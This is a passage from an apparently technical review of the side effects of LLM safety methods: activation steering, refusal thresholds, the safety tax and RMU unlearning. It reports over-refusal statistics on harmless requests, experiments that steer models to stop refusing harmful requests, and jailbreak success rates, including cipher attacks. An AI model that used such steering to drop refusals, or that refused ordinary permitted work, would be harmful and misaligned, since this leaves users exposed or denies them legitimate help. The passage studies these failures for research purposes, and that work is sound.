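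The examples used to compute a vector can also link two behaviours. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) made the vectors for warmth and sycophancy perpendicular, but its data contained hardly any examples that were warm without being sycophantic. Developers face a similar difficulty when they want a model to resist unsupported objections but still accept good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) explores perpendicular vectors for this problem but does not present them as a full solution.

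Researchers can sometimes combine almost perpendicular steering vectors without one overwriting another. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports this for vectors controlling an answer's language, its conciseness and compliance with harmful requests. These behaviours are less related to one another than warmth and sycophancy are, so they may already have been easy to separate.

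### COAST and the length of an activation

COAST solves the minimum-disturbance problem while keeping the activation's length fixed, because changing the length can itself make a model perform worse (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*).

Activations of equal length are like points on a globe, with the target direction at the north pole. All points with the desired alignment with the target direction lie on one line of latitude. An existing method called Slerp moves the activation straight north or south to that line. COAST starts from the point Slerp reaches, then moves along the line in small steps towards the point of least disturbance, using a matrix M estimated from ordinary text.

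Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to stop refusing harmful requests, and measured their accuracy on six short tests of knowledge and reasoning. At the same attack success rate, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than models steered with plain addition. The next table compares COAST with Slerp, using results averaged over a range of steering strengths.

| | Attack success, Slerp | Attack success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
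|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Plain addition did more damage than necessary. Slerp, which does not use M, did almost as well as COAST, so most of COAST's advantage over addition seems to come from preserving the activation's length rather than from the minimum-disturbance calculation.

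The calculated disturbance predicted accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on each of the six tests. But the data came from two methods at various steering strengths, and almost any quantity that grows with strength would correlate with falling accuracy. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that M weights the directions correctly.

### SKOP and the rerouting of attention

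Attention is the part of each layer that lets a model use information from earlier tokens. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token so far. Each token's score is the dot product of its key with the query, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adds a steering vector r to the queries, which changes each token's score in proportion to r·k, where k is the token's key. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so this steering works only by moving attention from some tokens to others.

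Some of these shifts in attention do harm. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens. Plain steering often moved attention from them to the remaining tokens, called the tail. In one maths problem, the steered model wrote that the prompt did not give the price of a pizza, although the price was there.

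Preventing every shift of attention would also prevent the steering from having any effect. An approximate version, which removed only the directions responsible for 20% of the variation in keys, still eliminated most of the effect.

SKOP removes only the parts of r that move attention between the focus tokens and the tail. Suppose two focus tokens have the keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), and one tail token has the key (0, 0). The differences between focus and tail keys have the same second-moment matrix as in the first example, with 9 and 1 on the diagonal. The next table shows what happens if the focus tokens start with scores of 4 and the tail token with 0.

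| Vector added to the query | Scores | Attention on focus tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4, 0 | 99% |
| r = (−1, 1) | 2, 0, 0 | 89% |
| r without its first component | 5, 3, 0 | 99% |

The remaining vector moves attention from the second focus token to the first, so it can still influence the answer. In real models, SKOP makes this correction only in the 20% of heads where steering disturbs focus tokens most.

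Luo and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards truthfulness and three other traits. The table gives the truthfulness score and the average score on four ability tests (instruction following, science questions, common sense and maths). The ability scores are averages over all four kinds of steering.

| | Truthfulness | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Plain query steering | 66.1 | 26.6 |
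| SKOP | 65.9 | 55.5 |
| SADI, which adapts the vector to each prompt | 75.9 | 45.4 |
| Conditional steering | 58.2 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 55.4 | 34.2 |

SKOP improved truthfulness as much as plain query steering did, but reduced ability by only 4 points instead of 33. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a given gain in truthfulness always causes the same loss of ability. A tradeoff may remain, since SADI made the model more truthful than SKOP did but less able. Fine-tuning reduced ability less than plain query steering did, as Wolf and colleagues expected, but much more than SKOP did.

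Luo and colleagues used samples from ability benchmarks to choose which attention to protect, so the table mostly measures abilities that SKOP was designed to protect. In a separate test, the model had to find facts hidden in texts of about 16,000 tokens while steering made it put its answers in quotation marks. Accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with plain query steering and 88.2% with SKOP, so the protection extended only partly to this different kind of task.

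### AlphaSteer and unused dimensions

AlphaSteer uses the zero-cost case to make models refuse jailbreak prompts without refusing harmless ones. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the fixed steering vector with one that depends on the activation:

h' = h + λΔh

The matrix Δ should turn harmless activations into zero and harmful ones into the refusal vector r. Sheng and colleagues restrict Δ to the dimensions that a sample of harmless prompts uses least, so its effect on harmless prompts is small but not exactly zero. They then use least squares to fit Δ so that it turns harmful activations into r.

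Because every harmful prompt has the same goal, r, their solution simplifies to

h' = h + λ(w·h) r

where w is a fitted vector. AlphaSteer therefore always pushes along the refusal direction, and only the strength varies. Suppose the second number in an activation is always 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. Then w = (0, 0.5) gives strengths of 0 and 1. A disguised harmful prompt whose second number is 0.4 would get a strength of only 0.2, and might still succeed.

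The next table gives the average success rate of seven jailbreak attacks, then an average usefulness score. The score covers harmless questions that sound harmful, general instructions and two maths tests.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52%, 67.1 | 79%, 77.6 | 75%, 63.8 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 0%, 29.1 | 0%, 19.7 | 1%, 2.4 |
| Conditional steering | 19%, 30.2 | 33%, 30.1 | 27%, 25.3 |
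| AlphaSteer | 8%, 67.3 | 3%, 75.9 | 2%, 62.4 |

AlphaSteer stopped most attacks and reduced usefulness by at most 1.7 points. Its weakest result was on Llama-3.1-8B, where 37% of attacks written in cipher still succeeded, possibly because they differ too much from the harmful prompts used to fit w. Applying the refusal vector to every prompt stopped all of the cipher attacks.

A later paper, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), reports less favourable results for AlphaSteer. It proposes a rival method that adjusts the strength of steering for each token. On three models, this method gave a better trade-off between steering and general knowledge than AlphaSteer. AlphaSteer's performance fell most on Qwen2.5-7B, so its earlier good results on that model may depend on the choice of prompts and tests.

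### Steering only when a condition holds

Conditional steering keeps the same steering vector but restricts when it is applied. The best-known version, CAST, compares the prompt's activation with a condition vector and steers only if their similarity passes a threshold. If this test always classified prompts correctly, steering would have no side effects on harmless prompts.

In practice, the condition sometimes misclassifies prompts. When Sheng and colleagues tested CAST, all three models scored 0% on both maths tests, compared with 44–96% without steering. They think the condition treated the maths problems as harmful requests, so the models refused them. Yet CAST barely increased refusals of harmless questions that sound harmful, so a developer who tested only with such questions would have missed the problem.

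Even an accurate condition can trigger steering on many harmless requests. Suppose it detects 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, it triggers steering on 99 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. That is far better than steering on all 99,900 harmless requests, but the responses to those 999 are still subject to the full side effects.

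Siu and colleagues tested steering with their filter for disruptive vectors, without the filter, and in a conditional setting that drops the filter but uses CAST's rule to decide when to steer.

Conditional steering removed refusal as effectively as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. It was usually the most effective setting for reducing hallucination, and it added only minor side effects there. Smaller side effects should usually mean less harm, because harmful changes accounted for 84% of the total when the 990 measured side effects were squared and summed.

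The condition triggered too often on bias questions. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the questions' resemblance to the harmless instructions used to calibrate it. That may not fully explain the problem, because the condition distinguished one kind of bias from harmless instructions at least as well as it did factual hallucination. It scored 0.76–0.98 for that kind of bias and 0.70–0.95 for hallucination on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Both bias tests and several of the side-effect tests offer a fixed choice of answers, so the condition may have partly detected this format.

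Side effects also remained when conditional steering worked. Steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting documents left it more likely to comply with harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral questions.

A condition can also apply to single tokens. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026), a classifier sets a boundary m between honest and dishonest activations. If a token's honesty score ρ is below m, one of the methods adds 2(m − ρ) to it, which reflects the score across the boundary. With m = 4, a score of 1 becomes 7, a score of 3.9 becomes 4.1, and a score of 6 stays the same. Tokens closer to the boundary get smaller corrections, so a mistake there does less harm.

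Herbster and colleagues used system prompts to make Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B dishonest or dismissive, then tried to reverse this by steering. Uniform steering and the two token-level methods all restored much of the wanted behaviour. The token-level methods caused less repetition in long conversations and generally preserved the models' abilities better, but one variant, which moves every low score to a fixed target, reduced Llama's abilities when used to steer the model towards honesty.

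### Protected, measured and unmeasured behaviour

How far these results count against a fixed cost depends on which other behaviours the researchers protected or measured.

| Method | Protected by design | Measured | Neither, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAST | Directions common in ordinary text | Knowledge and reasoning | Flattery |
| SKOP | Attention to focus tokens in sampled tasks | Four abilities, finding facts in long texts | Refusal of harmful requests |
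| AlphaSteer | Activations on sampled harmless prompts | Over-refusal, instruction following, maths | Political bias |
| Conditional steering (Siu and colleagues) | Prompts that do not meet the condition | 18 datasets, from refusal to moral judgement | Acting as an agent over many steps |
| Token-level steering | Tokens already on the wanted side | Knowledge, conversation, repetition | Over-refusal |

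SKOP preserves 29 points of ability that plain query steering loses. If suppressing a behaviour only moved the harm elsewhere, some unmeasured behaviour would have to be worse under SKOP than under plain query steering, by enough to offset those 29 points. Nothing in how SKOP works suggests why that should happen. To test this directly, researchers could repeat Ong and colleagues' measurements of 67 behaviours with both methods, at strengths that change the target behaviour equally.

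## Missed harms and needless refusals after refusal training

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can still answer some of them (missed harms) or refuse harmless ones (needless refusals). Training that reduces one kind of mistake often increases the other, though how much depends on how well the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Refusal as a threshold

Suppose a model gives each request a score for how harmful it seems, and refuses if the score is above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of harmful requests follow one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap because some harmless requests sound dangerous ("How do I kill a Python process?") and some harmful ones sound harmless.

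| Distance between the curves | Threshold | Missed harms | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (the midpoint) | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 (the midpoint) | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 prevents most of the missed harms, but the model then refuses half of all harmless requests. Moving the curves further apart improves this tradeoff, so that both errors can be rare at the same time.

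Even along one frontier, the sum of the two error rates varies. It is 32% at the midpoint and 52% at the lower threshold. Near the midpoint, reducing missed harms by one percentage point adds about one point of needless refusals, but near a threshold of 0 it adds more than seven.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made under uncertainty, works backwards from the error rates to the curves. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F is the share of harmless ones it refuses, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, then

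distance between the curves = z(H) − z(F)

threshold, measured from the midpoint = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

In the second row of the table, H is 97.7% and F is 50%, so z(H) is 2 and z(F) is 0. The distance is therefore 2 and the threshold is 1 below the midpoint, as expected.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used these formulas to find out what changes with the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's request. Across 13 models, the threshold averaged 0.30 above the midpoint with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 above it with prompts that stressed helpful answers. It was lower with the refusal prompts in every model. The distance between the curves varied greatly between models but much less between prompts, from 2.25 with prompts that stressed evidence to 2.46 with those that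 stressed helpful answers.

For a model with a distance of 2.4, that threshold change would cut missed harms from 26% to 18% and raise needless refusals from 4.0% to 6.7%. More detailed instructions also made models refuse more, but did not reliably make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The results are more certain for the ten open models, which answered 850 requests each, than for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered only 28 to 30.

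A single refusal score is a simplification, since models have several directions for different kinds of refusal. The threshold model still explains why a jailbreak can work on a strict model. The jailbreak lowers the request's score without changing the threshold. Distance from the threshold on plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles disguised ones. Steering against over-refusal had its largest side effect on these disguised requests.

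### Over-refusal from XSTest to current models

XSTest, the first test devoted to over-refusal, has 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, the safer ones tended to refuse harmless requests more often, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) recount in *RefusalBench*.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found no such pattern across 21 open models, where the correlation between needless refusals and harmful answers was −0.03. The table gives four of the paper's results on OR-Bench. The last two columns are calculated with the formulas above, counting every harmful prompt that did not produce a harmful answer as a refusal.

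| Model | Needless refusals | Harmful answers | Implied distance | Implied threshold, from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 3.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 5.4 | −0.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 1.4 | −0.5 |

The implied figures are rough, because a model can respond to a harmful prompt safely without refusing and Qwen gave so few harmful answers. Still, Llama and DeepSeek seem to differ mostly in their threshold for refusing. Qwen is better than both at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and Airavata, a Hindi model, is much worse.

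Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that missed harms and needless refusals do not trade off in any predictable way, but a correlation across models is not enough to show this. Differences in the models' refusal thresholds make the two errors move in opposite directions, while differences in the distance between harmful and harmless requests make them move together. These effects can cancel out, leaving no correlation across models even though each model may still face a tradeoff.

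The harmful-answer rates are also less certain than the needless-refusal rates. Two AI judges agreed almost perfectly about which models refused too much (a correlation of 0.99) but much less about which gave harmful answers (0.36). Averages also hide differences between social groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts about social groups overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

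*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated, meaning that newer models make few mistakes on them. Specialised subjects are harder. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three requests about protein design. The requests in each set share a task but differ in whether the protein comes from a human (harmless), a serious pathogen (borderline) or a source that biosecurity rules control, such as a toxin (dual-use, meaning that the answer could serve research or harm). Another 15 requests were plainly harmful. The table shows refusal rates for some of the 19 models they tested in May 2026.

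| Model | Harmless | Dual-use | Plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |

Between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, needless refusals more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use requests could not rise any further. On this test, the stricter threshold did almost nothing except increase needless refusals, though it may have stopped disguised requests of a kind the test does not include. Kimi refused more than Grok overall but hardly distinguished harmless requests from dual-use ones. Its curves are 0.3 apart by the formula above, compared with 2.8 for Grok.

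Gemini refused nearly all the plainly harmful requests but few of the dual-use ones, so its measured refusal rate depends heavily on which harmful requests are tested. Refusing so few dual-use requests might be a fault or good judgement, because they are framed as legitimate research and nobody has established that a model should refuse them all. Gemini also gave partial answers to 64% of the dual-use requests, which a simple count of refusals would not show.

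These figures describe products, which can include separate filters as well as a trained model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports filter and model refusals separately for Opus 5. Of the 1,584 refusals on 7,664 prompts, 794 came from a filter before the request reached the model, and 517 of those were on prompts labelled harmless. The rise in refusals from Opus 4.5 to 4.7 could also come from a filter, and if so, it would not be evidence about the side effects of refusal training.

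### Judging the answer as well as the request

The threshold model assumes that a language model either refuses or answers in full. OpenAI's safe-completion training also allows partial answers. For instance, a model asked how car thieves work may describe well-known methods in general terms without giving instructions. That answer can satisfy a curious reader and be of little use to a thief, so missed harms and needless refusals can both fall even if the model is no better at guessing who is asking.

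Training has two stages. Supervised examples first teach the model to choose between a full answer, a limited one, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer on a scale from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and multiplies the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and full instructions score 1 and 0. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.1, 0.6 and 0, so the model learns to give the overview. But an answer that breaks the rules slightly, scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, would earn 0.72, more than the overview. How strictly the model follows the rules therefore depends on how steeply the safety score falls for minor breaches.

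OpenAI tested the method on two versions of a model resembling its o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer than the refusal-trained one when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe otherwise. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version, and rated a third fewer of them clearly unsafe. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

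This is some of the best evidence that a developer can move the frontier, because the comparison holds the rest of the training constant. The helpfulness scores from automatic graders deserve more caution. The largest gain, more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, came on malicious prompts, where a bare refusal scores 1 and concrete alternatives score 3. The graders also scored helpfulness only for safe answers. If the refusal-trained model answers an ambiguous question in full and breaks the rules, that answer is left out of its average, however useful it was, while the safe-completion model's limited answer to the same question still counts. This exclusion could explain part of the difference in scores. The human reviewers compared helpfulness without it and still preferred safe completions.

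On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably minor, because the safe-completion version's unsafe answers were less severe on average. All the prompts concerned safety, so the experiment did not test whether the method affects maths, coding or honesty. Redirecting users also doesn't always help them, even when it looks helpful. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, classifies replies that steer the conversation to another topic as refusals. By that definition, safe completions could replace one kind of refusal with another.

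### The safety tax on reasoning

Refusal training may also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training a Qwen model on worked reasoning, and trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with the same brief thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning about safety.

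| | Average on three maths and science tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Training with SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues describe this tradeoff as seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

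Two datasets are too few to establish that. DirectRefusal shows the model the same short thought a thousand times, which could teach it to think briefly about everything, including maths. The results also vary with the model. In a DeepSeek model of the same size, SafeChain lowered the score on the science test by only one point, which could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the data suited this model because a related DeepSeek model had written them. But the safety gain was also smaller, with harmful answers falling only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

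Later work has tried to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that builds training examples to activate a model's existing safety knowledge, and another that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data gives a better tradeoff, so the brevity of DirectRefusal may not be the whole problem. *SAVeR²* (2026) first trains a model to reason about safety, then applies reinforcement learning on moderately difficult requests, using rewards that a program can verify.

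In one early comparison of remedies for the tax in ordinary chat models, merging models by combining their weights worked best. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, earlier remedies reduced the tax but left a slight loss. This pattern is consistent with a trade-off that better methods can reduce. It is still unknown whether they can eliminate the remaining loss.

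### Truthfulness against refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that making Llama-3-8B more truthful also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. This happened with two published methods, one that strengthens attention heads linked to true answers and one that pushes activations in a learned "truthful" direction.

They then built their own direction by training a very small addition to the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Steering along this direction made the model less accurate, and steering against it made the model more accurate. The table shows accuracy and the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

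| Steering against falsehood | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| Strength 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| Strength 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Strength 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| Strength 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% |
| Strength 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

The trade-off between accuracy and attack success varies with steering strength. Going from strength 3 to strength 4 raised accuracy by about 3 points and attack success by 41, while the next step raised accuracy by another 3 points and attack success by only 6. A refusal threshold could explain this pattern, since a small increase in steering would have little effect until many harmful requests were close to it. Steering in random directions at the same strengths would show how much of the damage comes from steering towards truthfulness and how much from strong steering of any kind, but the main experiments do not include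 that check.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the conflict to attention heads that contribute to both false answers and refusal. When they altered the 20 heads with the most overlap, attacks succeeded much more often. This confirms that these heads matter for refusal, but altering heads that support only refusal might have had the same effect. They also warn that aggressive safety training suppresses knowledge. Their experiments mostly examine whether making a model more truthful weakens refusal, and do not test whether refusal training makes a model less truthful.

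The conflict was avoidable in at least one setting. Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless common-sense questions while blocking weight updates along directions associated with refusal. Afterwards, attack success was 0.6%, slightly below its starting point, and a TruthfulQA score had risen from 34.8 to 36.5. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model raised attack success to 9.2%.

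The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its training included 200 harmful prompts that ordinary fine-tuning did not use. The paper also overstates the new method's advantage in average common-sense accuracy. It reports 19 points, but the seven scores it lists for ordinary fine-tuning average 68.7%, not the stated 56.2%, so the advantage is about 6 points.

### Defences against one risk that affect others

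Meng and colleagues used a framework called CrossRiskEval to test 12 defences on nine risks, more combinations than any of these studies covered. The framework groups the risks under safety, fairness and privacy, and classifies each side effect as a conflict, a synergy or neutral.

Defences meant to improve safety had mixed effects on privacy. They made three of five models significantly better at refusing direct requests for private information. But in four of the five, they also increased leaks of real email addresses from the training data, by between 3% and 52% of the starting rate. In the leak test, the model completes phrases such as "the email address of [name] is", which look less like requests, so a model may learn to refuse direct requests but still complete these phrases.

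Eight of the nine defences against unfairness and privacy risks significantly increased both missed harms and needless refusals. For example, DAMA, a method that edits a model's weights to reduce gender stereotypes, raised Llama-2-7B's compliance with harmful instructions by 72% relative to its starting value and its needless refusals by 20%. In the threshold model, a change of threshold would raise one error and lower the other, so these models seem to have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which worsens the trade-off between the two errors.

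The evidence that each defence caused these changes is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Meng and colleagues ran each test five times on one published copy of each model. Repeated runs can show that two copies differ, but not that retraining with the same defence would produce the same difference. The runs varied so little that even a change of half a percent counted as significant.

Meng and colleagues attribute the conflicts to "conflict-entangled" neurons, which increase one risk and decrease another. In one Mistral model, 26 of the about 458 neurons linked to fairness had opposite effects on fairness and privacy. After safety defences were applied, the change in such neurons' activity matched the direction of the measured side effect in four of five models. If a match and a mismatch were equally likely in each model, at least four matches would occur 19% of the time. A stronger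 test would apply the same defence while holding those neurons fixed.

### Separating refusal from fine-tuning

When a model gets worse at maths after refusal training, the refusals may not be the cause, because any further training on a narrow set of examples can disturb other abilities. To test whether the refusals are responsible, an experiment needs a second copy of the model, trained for just as long on data of the same format and length but without refusals. None of these studies includes that full comparison.

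| Study | What it compares | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, controlled pair | Two kinds of safety training, with the rest of the training the same | The difference between the two kinds, but not the total cost of either |
| Huang and colleagues | One model before and after training on each of two safety datasets | The effect of the choice of data |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | One model before and after harmless fine-tuning | The effect of fine-tuning on refusal |
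| Meng and colleagues | Published models with and without a defence | The combined effect of the defence and any other training |
| Weidener and colleagues | Successive products | The combined effect of every change between versions |

Researchers often define the safety tax in a way that does not separate the effect of safety itself from the effect of the training method. *SAVeR²*, for example, defines it as any fall in reasoning performance between the original model and the safety-trained one, and attributes the whole fall to safety training. This is a reasonable measure of how much performance a developer loses by using a particular method, but it does not show that safety itself causes the loss.

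Two results suggest that fine-tuning alone causes at least part of the damage. Huang and colleagues also trained LIMO-32B, another reasoning model, on SafeChain. Its score on the science test fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, but its rate of harmful answers did not improve (29.5% before and 30.5% after), so greater safety cannot explain the loss of accuracy. In the common-sense experiment, training that contained no harmful requests weakened refusal. Refusal training can even reduce refusals through likelihood displacement, without any competing goal.

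The missing experiment would take little computing time, since Huang and colleagues' training on DirectRefusal took about ten minutes on eight processors. It would replace the dataset's harmful questions with harmless ones and its refusals with short, correct answers, keeping the same brief thought before each answer. If the reasoning average again fell from 63% to about 32%, the cause would be the format or the amount of training. A much smaller drop would make learning to refuse the likelier explanation.

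## What is lost when knowledge is unlearned

Unlearning a dangerous subject often makes a model worse at related subjects, and much of the dangerous knowledge can come back. Models never trained on the subject keep their unrelated abilities and are much harder to retrain on it, but they also lose some related knowledge.

### Three outcomes that look alike

If a model answers questions about a dangerous virus no better than chance after unlearning, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the weights but no longer affect the answers. Or the unlearning may have damaged the model so badly in this area that it also fails harmless questions about the topic.

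Questions on nearby topics can reveal such damage. Relearning tests, which train the model a little more to see whether the knowledge returns, can reveal what remains in the weights. But a model can resist relearning because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning tests on 11 altered copies of Llama-3.1-8B. After representation misdirection (RMU), which had changed the model mainly on the target topics, relearning raised accuracy on those topics by 27 percentage points. Copies that had changed heavily on all topics regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed, so a developer who looked only at relearning would have judged them the safest.

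Multiple-choice tests can also mislead, because a model can score above chance without the knowledge being tested. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the usual test of hazardous biology knowledge, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### Facts that depend on one another

Forgetting a fact involves losing some related knowledge. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that measles spreads through the air. A model that has truly forgotten this should no longer be able to work out that people can catch measles in a room that a patient left an hour earlier, because that follows from the forgotten fact.

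A model that has unlearned the fact that measles is airborne can still infer it if it knows that the virus infects the airways, that coughing releases tiny droplets, and that one patient can infect a dozen unvaccinated people. Thorough forgetting would therefore have to remove some of these facts too, although each is useful in its own right.

The model may also lose facts with no logical connection to the target. You can't work out the symptoms of mumps from how measles spreads, but texts often mention the two diseases together because one vaccine covers both. Training that suppresses knowledge of one disease may therefore suppress knowledge of the other. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between unavoidable losses, which come from how knowledge fits together, and incidental ones, which come from words and topics that occur together. A better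 method could prevent the incidental losses.

### How representation misdirection works

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with WMDP, a set of several thousand multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They used biology papers and passages about hacking as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set.

RMU's forget loss, ‖h − c u‖², pulls the activations h on the forget set towards c u, a random vector of length c. Its retain loss, ‖h − h₀‖², weighted by α, keeps activations on the retain set near their original values h₀. Both losses apply at one early layer, and training changes the weights of only three layers.

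For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 50, so the target is (30, 40). A hazardous token with activation (3, 1) has a forget loss of 27² + 39² = 2,250. If an ordinary token's activation drifts from (2, 5) to (2.1, 5), its retain loss is only 0.01. Multiplied by α = 1,200, the value Li and colleagues used for the model Zephyr-7B, that loss adds 12 to the total. Training therefore moves hazardous activations a long way while barely changing ordinary ones.

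The forget loss reaches zero at the target, so RMU has a natural stopping point, unlike gradient ascent. Later layers cannot properly process the unusually long activations, and the model often produces gibberish on hazardous prompts. An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues then found that the length of the activations mattered, not their direction, so they switched to a random direction.

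### What RMU preserved and what it damaged

The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning. The last four rows come from MMLU, the broad knowledge test. Random guessing would score 25% in every row.

| | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
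| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

RMU removed all measurable knowledge of virology from two of the three models, though the overall MMLU score barely fell. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a fall of 26 points in one lowers the average by less than half a point. Nothing in the retain set protected virology. Li and colleagues had also collected general biology papers to protect such knowledge, but RMU worked better with a retain set unlike the forget set, because training on similar text restored some of what RMU was removing.

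RMU still did far less damage than an older method, LLMU. On Zephyr-7B, LLMU lowered the hazardous-biology score by only 4 points but cut the MMLU score by 13, while RMU removed much more knowledge with a much smaller loss of general ability. The size of that loss therefore depended on the method used, not just on how much knowledge was removed.

Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove harmless subjects from Zephyr-7B, choosing a related subject to preserve in each case.

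| Subject removed | Accuracy on it | Related subject | Accuracy on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% |
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% |

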